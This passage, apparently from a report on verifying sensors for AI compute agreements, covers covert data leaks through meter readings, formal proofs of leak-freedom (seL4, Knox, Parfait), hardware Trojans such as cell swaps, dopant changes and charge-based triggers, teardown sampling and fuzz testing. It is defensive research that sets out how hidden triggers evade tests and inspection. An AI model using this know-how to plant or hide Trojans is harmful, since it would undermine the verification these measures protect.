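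The random number should come from the prover or from a coin-flip protocol. If the verifier's sensor chooses it, the sensor can try different numbers until the hash contains the bits to be leaked. The same method can leak data through a DSA signature. The prover then has to store the number for as long as the verifier may ask to see the data.

Each check still reveals something. Patton and Podvig propose one demonstration every six months and calculate that this would disclose only 20 empty silos in ten years. But their procedure opens two entries each time to guard against duplicates in the list, then demonstrates only one of the two silos. As many as 40 names could therefore become public.

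### How coarse can a reading be?

The prover can reduce all of these leaks by giving the verifier less information, but the verifier may then miss a violation. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a later missile treaty used no sensors in the silos and let the Russians name, for example, 20 silos that the Americans would then uncover so that Russian satellites could see inside. Suppose the Russians had done this with the field of 1,000 silos and the agreed limit of 100 missiles. If the field held 100 missiles, they would expect to see about two. If they raised the alarm only when they saw five or more, they would wrongly accuse an honest country about 4 per cent of the time, but they would catch a country with 200 missiles only about 37 per cent of the time.

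The parties can choose how precise a power meter's readings are and how often it sends them. The table shows the effect of precision for a 100-megawatt site whose meter sends one reading per hour, again assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Precision | Most the readings can carry | Size of one step | Chips that one step could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 288 bits per day | 24 kilowatts | 17 |
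| 8 bits | 192 bits per day | 390 kilowatts | 280 |
| 4 bits | 96 bits per day | 6,250 kilowatts | 4,500 |

Cutting each reading from 12 bits to 8 loses the verifier almost no useful precision if the meter's error is half a per cent of full scale, because that error is already equivalent to about 360 chips. The extra precision in the first row would therefore be useful mostly for hiding messages. Cutting from 8 bits to 4 only halves the possible leak but makes it possible to hide 16 times as many chips.

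Sending readings less often is usually better. Baker and colleagues are concerned with computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. An undeclared training run on 4,000 chips would raise an 8-bit weekly average by 14 steps for as long as it lasted. The readings could carry only 8 bits a week, so leaking a 256-bit key through them would take 32 weeks.

A weekly average is much less useful for detecting short violations. If the same 4,000 chips did forbidden work for an hour, the average would rise by less than a tenth of a step. An agreement that prohibited brief uses of AI, such as a single dangerous experiment, would need much more frequent readings, so the prover would have to accept a larger possible leak.

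## Can mathematics prove that the device's logic leaks nothing?

Suppose the parties agree that a power meter will send one 8-bit average every hour. The prover then needs to know that the meter's software and circuits send only that number. Testing cannot rule out a hidden switch triggered by a particular sequence of readings, because a meter that takes a 12-bit reading every second could receive any of 2^43,200 sequences in an hour, which is too many to test.

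A proof can cover every sequence at once. People describe the device in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step of their argument about it. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists such proofs about information flow in several small operating systems, a conference-management system and a social platform.

### An operating-system kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory and the processor and keeps programs from interfering with each other. A gateway might use a kernel called seL4 to separate the program that reads the prover's traffic from the program that sends messages to the verifier.

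*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves that the kernel can enforce this separation. The people who set up the system divide it into partitions and list the permitted flows of information between them. The proof shows that, except through timing, a program can learn about another partition's data only through those flows. It assumes that all programs are malicious and working together, so it would hold even if the verifier had written both of the gateway's programs.

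Murray and colleagues built on an earlier proof that seL4's 8,830 lines of C code match an abstract specification. This let them reason about the much simpler specification and apply the result to the code. The method works only if the specification leaves no choice open that could leak a secret. The project took 51 person-months, about 23 of them spent removing such choices, and the new proof was 27,756 lines long.

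The work exposed leaks that surprised even people who had used seL4 for years. For example, seL4 destroys an object in memory only when the last program with access to it gives up that access. A program that gave up its own access could see whether the object disappeared and learn whether another program was still using it, which is enough to send a hidden bit. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare reference to each shared object, stored where no program can delete it.

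The 2013 proof holds only if the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of low-level code are correct, and if attached devices cannot write directly to memory. Fast network cards normally write directly to memory, so a busy gateway would have trouble meeting that last condition.

The largest omission is timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs often share. One program can fill the cache with its own data, wait for another program to run, and then time how long it takes to reread that data. Slow reads show where the other program has pushed data out. If that program pushes out different data depending on a secret, it can send the secret without writing a message.

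*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) formalised a defence called time protection. The kernel gives each partition its own section of the larger caches. It also clears the processor's internal memory whenever it switches partitions, and always waits as long as the slowest clearing could take, so the delay reveals nothing. Ordinary Intel and Arm processors had no instruction that could clear everything, but researchers added one to a simple open-source processor, which increased its area by only 0.4 per cent. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extended the approach to a more complex processor, slowing it by 1.0 per cent.

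The proof has taken longer than the hardware. Buckley and colleagues proved that a system has time protection if it meets certain conditions, but they had not yet connected that result to seL4's proofs, which contain more than a million lines. They also assumed a single processor core and partitions that never communicate, whereas a sensor has to pass its readings to the verifier. Funding for the verification began in 2019, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* page. Liang's undergraduate thesis, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025), demonstrated one of the missing steps on a small part of the kernel. Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection* (September 2026) still described the next steps towards a proof for one-way communication with no timing channel in the reverse direction.

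### Following a secret through a circuit

A simple sensor may not need an operating system, in which case the prover can examine its circuit directly. Digital circuits consist of gates, which combine bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

Suppose input *a* is public and input *b* is secret. To see whether the output reveals anything about *b*, we change *b* and check whether the output changes.

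| Public *a* | Secret *b* | Output | Output if *b* changes | Label for the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | public |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | public |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | secret |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | secret |

When *a* is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about *b*, but when *a* is 1, the output copies *b*. A cruder method would label the output secret in all four rows because one of the inputs is secret.

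Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009), in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*, turned this test into a rule for every gate. They tracked untrusted data, but UCSB's *Understanding Information Flow in Real Hardware with GLIFT* applies the same rule to secrets. Let *A* and *B* be 1 if the inputs *a* and *b* are secret, and 0 if they are public. The output of an AND gate is secret when:

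(*a* AND *B*) OR (*b* AND *A*) OR (*A* AND *B*) = 1

An engineer can track secrets through a whole circuit by connecting the rules for individual gates in the same pattern as the gates themselves. This also catches timing leaks, because if a secret determines when a wire changes from 0 to 1, the wire is labeled secret at the moments when its value could have been different if the secret had been different.

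Combining the rules can cause false alarms. If *x* is secret, the circuit "*x* AND NOT *x*" always outputs 0, but the rule labels the output secret because both inputs to the AND are secret. The method still never misses a leak through the logic, so the prover can rely on a "public" label. Removing all the false alarms can take an impractical amount of computation. *Imprecise Security Quality and Complexity Tradeoffs for Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (2016) notes that exact tracking is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large circuit.

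In an ordinary processor, the label "secret" soon spreads everywhere. Suppose a program skips an instruction if a secret bit is 0. The secret now affects which instruction the processor runs next and when every later instruction runs. Tiwari and colleagues point out that all the processor's registers, and perhaps all its memory, would then have to be labelled secret too.

They avoided this by building a processor that always follows the same path. It carries out the instructions for both outcomes of a decision and keeps only the results it needs. Its loops run a fixed number of times, and secret data cannot affect which memory addresses the processor uses. The processor could still run encryption software. Adding circuits to track the labels while it ran made it 70 per cent larger, but reduced its clock speed only from 131 to 129 megahertz.

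Designers can also check a design before they build anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced SecVerilog in *A hardware design language for timing-sensitive information-flow security*. It extends the common circuit-design language Verilog with security labels, which software then checks, including for timing channels.

Labels show whether a secret can affect an output, but not whether a meter's output reveals anything beyond the agreed reading.

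### Comparing a device with its specification

Knox, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses this question for hardware security modules, which are small devices that store secret keys and perform a few operations with them. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) start with a short specification of what the device should do, then prove that its complete circuit and software together do this and reveal nothing more.

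The proof relies on an imaginary program called an emulator, which has to reproduce the signals on the device's wires at every clock tick, whatever an attacker sends. The emulator cannot look inside the device and can only use the operations in the specification. If such an emulator exists, an attacker who watches the wires learns nothing that they couldn't have learned by using the specified operations and running the emulator themselves. The emulator must also be reasonably fast, because a very slow one could find a key by trying every possibility.

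One of the Knox devices stores a secret behind a PIN and should lock after ten wrong guesses. In an early version, the device took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the count after a correct one. An attacker could therefore cut the power after a correct guess would have reset the count but before a wrong one was recorded, and so try every PIN. The software gave correct answers and survived power cuts, so ordinary tests of either would have passed. But the proof failed, because no emulator could reproduce the device's behaviour without knowing the PIN.

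Knox could not handle the complex arithmetic of public-key signatures, which a sensor might need. Its successor, Parfait, divides the task into five levels, from the specification through program code to the circuit. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues prove in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024) that each level reveals no more than the one above it, and that these results combine into a single result for the whole device.

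The table compares the sizes of three of these systems, in lines of code.

| System | Circuit | Software | New proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, information flow | assumed correct | 8,830 | 27,756 |
| Knox, one-time-password token | 2,950 | 360 | 830 |
| Parfait, signing device | 13,500 | 2,300 | about 800 |

The seL4 and Parfait figures leave out earlier proofs that the new proofs reuse. Parfait also replaces some human work with computing time. Checking the signing device's hardware took 80 hours, compared with about six minutes for a simpler password device. Once the system existed, a developer needed ten new lines of proof and two hours to move it to a different processor.

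Parfait's signing device could help with subliminal channels. It uses a signature scheme similar to the DSA, but calculates the "random" number from a stored key and a counter by a fixed rule. The proof shows that the circuit always follows this rule, so the prover could know without any secret key that the design cannot send a hidden message. Zhao (2024) extended the definition behind Knox to devices that generate true random numbers, but a prover would probably prefer a sensor that makes no random choices.

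The device produces 1.1 signatures per second, about a twelfth of the speed of a commercial product. This is more than enough for a meter that sends one reading an hour.

### A proof for a simple meter

A hypothetical meter with no processor illustrates what such a proof could establish for a sensor. A converter supplies a 12-bit reading every second. The circuit adds up the readings and counts them. After 4,096 readings, or about 68 minutes, it sends the first eight bits of the 24-bit total and starts again from zero.

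Counting to 4,096 instead of 3,600 makes the circuit simpler, because it can divide by 4,096 just by ignoring some of the wires. A real division can take longer for some numbers than for others. The one-time-password token that Athalye and colleagues built with Knox leaked information through such timing differences until they rewrote the calculation to take constant time.

The meter needs 24 bits of memory for the total, 12 for the counter and 8 for the outgoing message, or 44 in all. A meter built to this design could not store a 256-bit key. Tiwari and colleagues' small processor needed 769 bits, not counting its main memory.

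An engineer could first label the readings secret and trace them through the gates. The total would become secret, but the counter would stay public because no reading affects it. Since the counter alone decides when the meter sends a message, the timing would be public too. The message's eight bits would be labeled secret, and the prover would have to approve them as the agreed output.

A Knox-style proof would then compare the circuit with its specification. The meter's secrets arrive on one side and the verifier watches the other, so the emulator would have to reproduce only the signals on the verifier's cable, using only the agreed averages. If it succeeded, the prover would know that any two histories of power use with the same averages produce identical signals on that cable, so the verifier could not tell from them whether the power rose in the first minute or the last.

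The proof would hold for every possible sequence of readings, so it would also rule out a hidden switch in the design. Baker and colleagues worry that a rival might have designed the chip with a back door. The proof would make this much less of a concern, provided that the prover could read the whole design.

The proof should cover the meter's startup. In another Knox device, the wires that select a component took a few ticks to settle after a restart, and in rare cases the component could receive a command nobody had sent. Athalye and colleagues say testing would probably have missed this.

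The meter must also show that its messages are genuine, and a message authentication code is a simpler way to do this than a signature. The device computes the code from the message and a secret key it shares with the verifier. If the method is deterministic, each message has only one valid code. *MAC-in-the-Box* (2020) describes a minimal device that only calculates such codes. Its proof shows that no outside observer could distinguish a model of the device from an ideal one that gives out codes and never reveals the key.

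Fixed-function circuits like these are hard to change. If the parties find a mistake, or later agree to take a different reading, they may have to replace every meter. Software would be easier to update, but each update would need a new proof, and attackers could also exploit the update mechanism.

A gateway is much harder to prove safe than a meter. Parfait's signing device runs at 100 megahertz, so at a million packets per second it would have 100 clock ticks for each packet. Just reading a 1,500-byte packet, four bytes at a time, would take 375 ticks. A faster processor would probably run instructions out of order, and Parfait cannot yet handle processors that do this. The designers could instead use many fixed-function circuits in parallel, but they would then have to prove that those circuits handle every permitted type of packet correctly.

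### Where the proof can fail

Murray and colleagues list three reasons why systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure: the reasoning was wrong, the assumptions were unrealistic, or the proven property was weaker than people thought. Machine checking almost eliminates errors in the reasoning but does much less about the other two problems.

A specification can permit a leak that nobody intended. Suppose the meter's specification let the verifier request the running total to check that the meter was working. By requesting it every second and subtracting each total from the next, the verifier could recover every reading. A meter that returned these totals correctly would pass the proof.

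Short specifications make such mistakes easier to find. The specification for Parfait's signing device has about 40 lines, which experts from both sides could read in an afternoon, but those lines refer to longer definitions of the cryptography. The specification for the Knox one-time-password token has 180 lines, ten of which form its core. The experts would also have to check about 100 lines that describe how to communicate with the device.

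Researchers have found several wrong assumptions about hardware. HACL\*, a cryptography library with machine-checked proofs, avoids using secrets in ways that affect its running time, but it assumes that multiplication always takes the same time. On one common Arm processor, multiplication time varies, so the library could leak its secrets there. The proofs for CHERI, a scheme for building memory protection into processors, covered only its instructions, which do not describe timing. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checked a processor's circuit instead and found security bugs, including one that could allow a timing attack similar to Meltdown, a well-known flaw in commercial processors.

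Designers can close this type of gap by proving that the circuit satisfies the assumptions that the software depends on. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's timing depends only on what a written contract allows, such as the memory addresses that a program uses. Knox and Parfait need no general contract because they check the actual software on the actual circuit.

The parties also have to trust the tools. Murray and colleagues suggest that small, independently written programs could recheck their proof, and two rival states could each write their own. Parfait relies on more software, including two compilers, a program that translates the circuit into mathematics, and an automatic solver called Z3. A serious mistake in any of these could make a false result look proved, and a state might suspect that its rival knows of such a mistake.

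The labor that proofs require limits how much the parties can prove. The three main seL4 proofs took about 30 person-years in total, or one person-year for every 300 lines of C code. At that rate, proving a million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years. Reusable tools such as Parfait have made proofs about small devices far less work, which is a strong reason to keep a sensor small.

AI systems that write proofs could reduce the work further. Neither party would have to trust the AI, because the proof assistant would reject any invalid step, whoever wrote it. The prover could even accept a proof from the verifier's AI. How much effort this would save on a sensor is unclear, since people would still have to decide what to prove and check that the specification matched what they intended. In the seL4 project, almost half of the effort went into changing the specification. An AI that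 helped write the specification would need much closer supervision, because a proof assistant cannot check whether a leak that the specification permits is a mistake.

All of these proofs treat signals on a wire as exact zeros and ones. On a real wire these are voltages, and a device could send a hidden message by sending some ones at a slightly higher voltage than others. Athalye and colleagues exclude these voltage differences from their proofs of Knox devices, along with radio emissions, heat and power use. Tiwari and colleagues also exclude untrusted hardware.

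The proof for the 44-bit meter would also cover only the design file, not the chip that a factory makes from it.

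## Can anyone check that the finished device matches its design?

Several parties handle a chip between its design file and the finished device, and any of them could change it. Software first turns the design into a layout, a set of drawings that shows the position of every transistor and wire. A factory uses these drawings to make stencils called masks, then uses the masks to print the circuit onto silicon layer by layer. Most firms that design chips do not own a modern factory, so they send the layout to another company, often in another country.

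The prover can look for changes by inspecting the chip's structure or by testing its behaviour. Inspection can reveal a hidden circuit that has never been active, but the most detailed kinds destroy the chip. Testing leaves the chip intact but reveals only what the chip does during the test.

### Looking inside a chip

Designers build most of a digital chip from standard cells, small ready-made blocks, such as AND gates, that each do one simple job. A factory typically offers a few hundred types of cell, and one chip may contain hundreds of thousands of copies. The transistors are at the bottom of the chip, in the silicon, with several layers of metal wiring above them. Short vertical connections called vias join the layers.

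X-ray tomography can map a chip's wiring without opening the chip. A computer combines X-ray pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image. The sharpest images need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and other methods that leave the chip whole show less detail, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). A prover could still X-ray every sensor with ordinary equipment to look for large additions, such as an extra chip or an antenna on the circuit board.

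Inspectors check individual cells with a scanning electron microscope, which forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface. They first have to grind or etch away whatever covers the layer they want to see. If they remove the silicon from the back, they can image all the cells after one round of preparation. Those images do not show the upper layers of wiring, so to check for a rerouted wire, inspectors would also have to remove the metal layers one by one.

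The inspectors then need a reference to compare with the images. One option is a "golden" chip, which they know to be free of Trojans. In a conference talk on Trojans, Becker (2013) raised the problem of how to get one. The prover could make its own golden chips from the shared design, since only the prover has to trust them for this purpose. It could also compare the images directly with the layout.

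### How many changes do inspectors find?

Endres Puschner and colleagues published a large test of this comparison in 2023. As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, they had four real chips and their layouts. They could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one member of the team made 40 small changes to the layouts. The others then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They took several thousand microscope images, lined them up with the layouts, and used software to flag cells that did not match.

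The chips came from four manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean smaller features. The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million.

Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a new method. They averaged images of 50 copies of each cell type to find where its vias should be. They then checked whether each cell on the chip looked more like another type than the one named in the layout. The table compares the two methods on 24 of the changes, each of which replaced one standard cell with another.

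| Generation | Puschner: found | Puschner: missed | Puschner: false alarms | Dorschel: found | Dorschel: missed | Dorschel: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 0 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, but bright flaws in the 65-nanometre images looked like vias and caused thousands of false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues write that they reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two. They recommend using both methods together. Once the images existed, analysing the 28-nanometre chip took about a day on a laptop and two to four hours of a person's time. The team developed the method on images that were already public, so a blind test on new chips would be stronger evidence.

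### Trojans that look like the original

Puschner's team chose its replacement cells more or less at random, but an attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different jobs. They found five pairs with identical via patterns on the 28-nanometre chip and one on each of the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. On the 65-nanometre chip, the closest pair was almost identical.

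In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. For example, a buffer passes on the bit it receives, while an inverter flips it. Dorschel and colleagues call such swaps "invisible inversions". Sharper images would not help much if the cells have the same shape, and the problem may get worse in newer generations, whose cells are more regular.

To show the danger, researchers swapped two cells in the layout of a 28-nanometre version of a small processor and three in a 65-nanometre version. The processor's permission check then approved every request. They did not manufacture the altered chips. In a gateway, a change like this could let the program that talks to the verifier read the prover's traffic, even if the operating system between them had been flawlessly proved correct. A tester who tried a forbidden operation would notice the fault, but making it appear only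 after a trigger would take many more swaps.

Designers can remedy this by leaving both cells of each look-alike pair out of their design. The factory could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble any cell in the design. For the 28-nanometre processor, avoiding the nine cell types involved increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent.

An attacker can also alter a chip without changing the shape of any part. Transistors work because manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014, first presented in 2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed changing the dopants in existing transistors. This can fix a transistor's input permanently at 0 or 1 without moving any wires. Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* quotes their claim that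 such Trojans resist detailed optical inspection and comparison with golden chips.

Becker and colleagues tried the idea on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Random number generators are attractive targets because predictable numbers can look random. If a Trojan fixed 96 bits of a 128-bit key in a pattern that only the attacker knew, the attacker would have to try only 2^32 keys (about four billion), which an ordinary computer can do quickly. A similar Trojan in the prover's random number generator could defeat a coin-flip protocol by letting the verifier predict the prover's number.

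Dopant Trojans can be detected in principle. Dorschel and colleagues point to microscope techniques that make differences in dopants visible, but expect it to be expensive and difficult to get good images of a whole chip this way. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) explains that dopant Trojans can only alter circuits that already exist, which makes it hard to give them a complicated trigger. Ordinary tests are therefore more likely to expose them.

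Yang and colleagues built a Trojan that avoids this weakness by adding a part as small as a single gate. The part stores a little electric charge each time a particular wire switches, and the charge gradually leaks away. Ordinary programs switch that wire too rarely for the charge to build up, but a program written to trigger the Trojan switches it often enough, and the Trojan then gives that program full control of the processor.

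The attack worked on all ten manufactured chips at every temperature from −25 to 100 degrees Celsius. None of five ordinary test programs triggered it. The Trojan took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip and used too little power to stand out from normal variation. A proof that deals only in zeros and ones could not represent the Trojan's slowly building charge, even if the Trojan were in the design. A microscope could in principle show the extra part in a space that the layout leaves empty, but the inspector would have to find it among hundreds of thousands of legitimate cells.

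These were all laboratory demonstrations. In 2014 Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. That is weak evidence that none existed, since a good Trojan would be hard to discover and a state that found one might keep it secret.

### How many devices should the prover take apart?

Since teardown destroys a device, the prover can take apart only a sample. Suppose 1 per cent of a very large batch is bad. The chance that 300 randomly chosen devices are all good is then 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the prover takes apart 300 devices and finds nothing wrong, it can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the batch is bad.

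This is a poor guarantee against a rival, because "less than 1 per cent" of a batch of 100,000 meters could still mean 999 Trojans. In a smaller batch, the verifier might need only one Trojan. The table shows what happens if the prover destroys 300 meters out of 1,000.

| Doctored meters among the 1,000 | Chance that the 300 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

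To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single doctored meter, the prover would have to destroy 950 of the 1,000.

These figures also hold only if a teardown always reveals the Trojan. Puschner's team found only half of the six cell swaps on its 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, destroying 300 meters would catch a single bad one only 15 per cent of the time. If the Trojan is invisible to the microscope, no number of teardowns will find it. People would also have to check about 27,000 false alarms, at 91 per chip for 300 chips.

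How an attacker inserts a Trojan affects how many devices contain it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a state could insert a back door during design, manufacture or packaging that would spread through an entire production run. A change to the masks, for instance, appears in every chip made from them, so one thorough teardown could be enough to find it. To tamper with only one meter, the verifier would have to make an altered chip separately and slip it into the batch, which would be expensive but probably within a state's budget.

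Random selection protects the prover in another way. Suppose a data centre needs ten gateways. The prover could order 200, choose ten at random to install, and take the other 190 apart. If the verifier has doctored one, the prover has a 5 per cent chance of installing it and, if teardown reveals the tampering, a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The verifier also can't ensure that the doctored gateway ends up on the most valuable link. If the device is simple and cheap, destroying 19 out of every 20 may be acceptable.

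The verifier can use the same approach. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) suggests making several copies of a nuclear sensor, choosing at random which one to use, and letting each side destroy unused copies to look for tampering. Both sides would have to guard the chosen copy once it is selected, because inspecting the other copies cannot show whether someone later swapped it for a different device.

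### Why ordinary tests miss hidden switches

A performance test checks whether a sensor gives accurate readings, keeps up with the traffic and works at high and low temperatures, but it is unlikely to set off a hidden switch.

Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. The next table shows how quickly the task grows.

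| Length of trigger | Time to try every value at a million per second |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 72 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 48 bits | 9 years |
| 64 bits | 585,000 years |

Each extra bit in the trigger doubles the tester's work but requires only a few more gates. Testing 1,000 identical devices at once would cut the time for a 64-bit trigger to 585 years, if all of them contained the Trojan. The tester also has to notice when the trigger works. If it only makes the sensor start storing data, the tester may see nothing unusual for months.

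An attacker who uses a short trigger risks having ordinary traffic set it off. If a gateway handled a million packets per second and each contained a random 32-bit number, a 32-bit trigger would go off by chance about once every 72 minutes. A Trojan in a busy device therefore needs a long trigger. If the attacker builds the circuit that recognises a long trigger from ordinary digital cells, the circuit is larger and easier to see under a microscope. The charge-storing part in Yang and colleagues' chip is troublesome because it provides a rare trigger without a large circuit.

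Testers can also measure a chip's power use, temperature or speed and compare the results with those of a golden chip. Yang and colleagues accept that this works well against large Trojans in simple circuits, but the extra power their own Trojan used was much smaller than the normal variation in their measurements. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical and functional tests because they are cheap, but as an addition to physical inspection, since the tests will miss a Trojan with a rare enough trigger.

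### Comparing a sensor with its earlier behaviour

Some tests look for changes in a sensor without trying to find the trigger directly. Fuzz testing feeds a system random inputs to see whether anything goes wrong. Differential fuzz testing gives the same random inputs to two versions of a system and compares the outputs. Vavrek and colleagues applied this idea to a radiation sensor of the kind that inspectors might use to check nuclear warheads. Their procedure has four steps:

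1. The inspector runs the sensor with a secret, random series of settings and records the results.
2. The host takes the sensor away to check that it is safe, and may tamper with it.
3. The two sides use the sensor for the inspection.
4. The inspector repeats the same series of settings and compares the new results with the old ones.

The sensor was a crystal that detects gamma rays, connected to a small computer running Linux. It measured a weak radioactive source for 30 seconds at a time, 100 times in each series. Each measurement produced a gamma-ray count for each of 1,024 energy channels.

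Radioactive decay is random, so the counts differ slightly even if nobody has touched the sensor. Vavrek and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each pair of measurements. If *a* and *b* are the old and new counts in a channel, the score is the average over all 1,024 channels of:

(*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

A score near 1 means that chance alone could explain the differences. A much higher score suggests tampering.

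They tried two kinds of tampering. In one, hidden code added 10 per cent to the counts, but only when the sensor's clock read between 2 and 3 pm, when the inspection was due. A host could use this to remove a tenth of the nuclear material from a warhead without the inspector noticing. The test set the clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm, so about a third of the measurements fell in the critical hour. After the tampering, 38 of the 100 scores were above the alarm level of 2, compared with none before it.

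In the other, a piece of hidden code compared the total count with the number the inspector expected, then added or deleted gamma rays to bring the two closer together. The test varied detector settings that should change the total, and the code was detectable because it corrected those changes. This time 70 of the 100 scores were above the alarm level. The researchers had raised that level to 4, probably because the detector's sensitivity had drifted between the two series. Even so, the untampered sensor caused one false alarm, perhaps because it had just started up.

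In both cases the hidden code replaced functions in a software library and left the measurement program unchanged. An inspector who compared only that program's hash with the original's would have found no difference. Fuzz testing can catch such changes because it tests the software, settings and detector together.

But these tests varied exactly the conditions that the hidden code depended on. If the code had been active for only one minute in a year, and the inspector had set the clock to random times in that year, the chance that any of 100 measurements overlapped with that minute would have been about 1 in 3,500. Vavrek and colleagues give the more realistic example of code that activates only when the sensor detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Their weak caesium source would never trigger such code.

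Smaller changes are also harder to detect. The part of the score due to tampering grows with the square of the change, so detecting a 1 per cent increase in the counts as clearly as a 10 per cent increase takes roughly 100 times as much data. Each 30-second measurement would take about 50 minutes, which gives temperature changes more time to affect the result. Some sensors offer little to test because their designers deliberately allow few settings and only a few bits of output.

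The method has a more basic limitation for the prover because it assumes that the sensor was clean when the first series began. This suits a verifier that built the sensor and worries about what the prover did to it. If the verifier planted a Trojan at the factory, the Trojan will be present during both series and the results will match. The prover could instead build its own copy from the shared design and compare it with the verifier's sensor, but it would still have to activate any hidden switch to see a difference.

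### Simple circuits and advanced processors

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the ways to attack a chip from design to manufacture and the available defences. They found no single technique sufficient, so they recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Because chip-making is secretive, they also propose neutral verification bodies and ways to share factory data without exposing trade secrets.

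Several checks are better than one if they miss different Trojans. A dopant Trojan may escape the microscope but is hard to hide from tests. Tests miss a Trojan with a 64-bit digital trigger, but a microscope can show the extra circuits it needs. But neither check works well on a chip that is too complex to examine fully. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) describes the same difficulty in checking the designs of large chips, where mathematical methods become hard to apply, simulations are slow, and fuzz testing produces many results that people have to sort through. AI tools can flag suspicious behaviour, but their reliability depends heavily on their data.

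The simplest sensors avoid most of these problems. If a power meter consists of a ring, a few resistors and a dial, an inspector can identify every part by eye, measure it and X-ray it without destroying anything. The meter has no chip that could hide a 64-bit trigger, but it also has no secret key, which would protect the readings from forgery.

A small digital chip is a compromise. The 44-bit meter, whose design would be simple enough to prove correct, might need about 200 standard cells. Puschner's team had roughly one false alarm for every 3,000 cells, which would mean about one for every 15 of these chips. At ten seconds per cell, a person could check every cell on 300 chips in about 170 hours. Checking the 1.5 million cells on Puschner's four chips the same way would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

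A Trojan would also be harder to hide. A circuit that recognised a 64-bit number arriving one bit at a time would normally have to store those 64 bits, which is more memory than the entire meter has. Designers could choose an older chip generation with larger features and avoid cells that look alike. The meter's adder would normally contain XOR cells, which look identical to their logical opposites in the 90-nanometre library, but four NAND cells can replace each one. The part that converts the current into numbers is not made of standard cells, so inspectors would need another way to check it. The key and the circuit for authenticating messages would also make the chip larger.

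AI chips are at the other extreme. Baker and colleagues point out that making one more secure could mean delaying it, replacing it or changing its supply chain, all of which would hurt its maker commercially. A separate sensor chip, by contrast, can be slow and use older technology.

The gateway cannot fully use this freedom, because its heavy traffic requires faster and more complex chips than a meter needs. Nuclear researchers have tried to make inspection easier by using vintage processors. Cankaya and colleagues instead designed their gateway so that the two sides never have to trust the same chip.

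## Can one-way links and passive parts replace trust in the electronics?

A prover that cannot check a sensor's chip can still control what enters and leaves the box around the sensor. Suppose the verifier's power meter sits in a closed metal case and sends its readings through a single optical fibre. The prover then needs to know what light can travel along that fibre and in which direction. A few simple optical parts can largely determine this, and both sides can inspect them.

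### Links that work in one direction

An ordinary fibre link has two fibres, each with a laser at one end and a light detector at the other, so data can travel both ways. A data diode allows only one direction, with only a laser on the sending side and only a detector on the receiving side. Without a laser, the receiving side cannot send a reply over the link, even if an attacker controls all its software.

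*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes the Fort Fox, a data diode sold by the Dutch company Fox Crypto. A photocell turns incoming light into an electrical signal, and a light source turns that signal back into light for the receiving network. The box has no software, programmable logic or memory, and its output port cannot detect light. *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, 2025) describes a smaller Danish device that plugs into the receiving computer. Its input port has a light detector and no light source, and its output is electrical.

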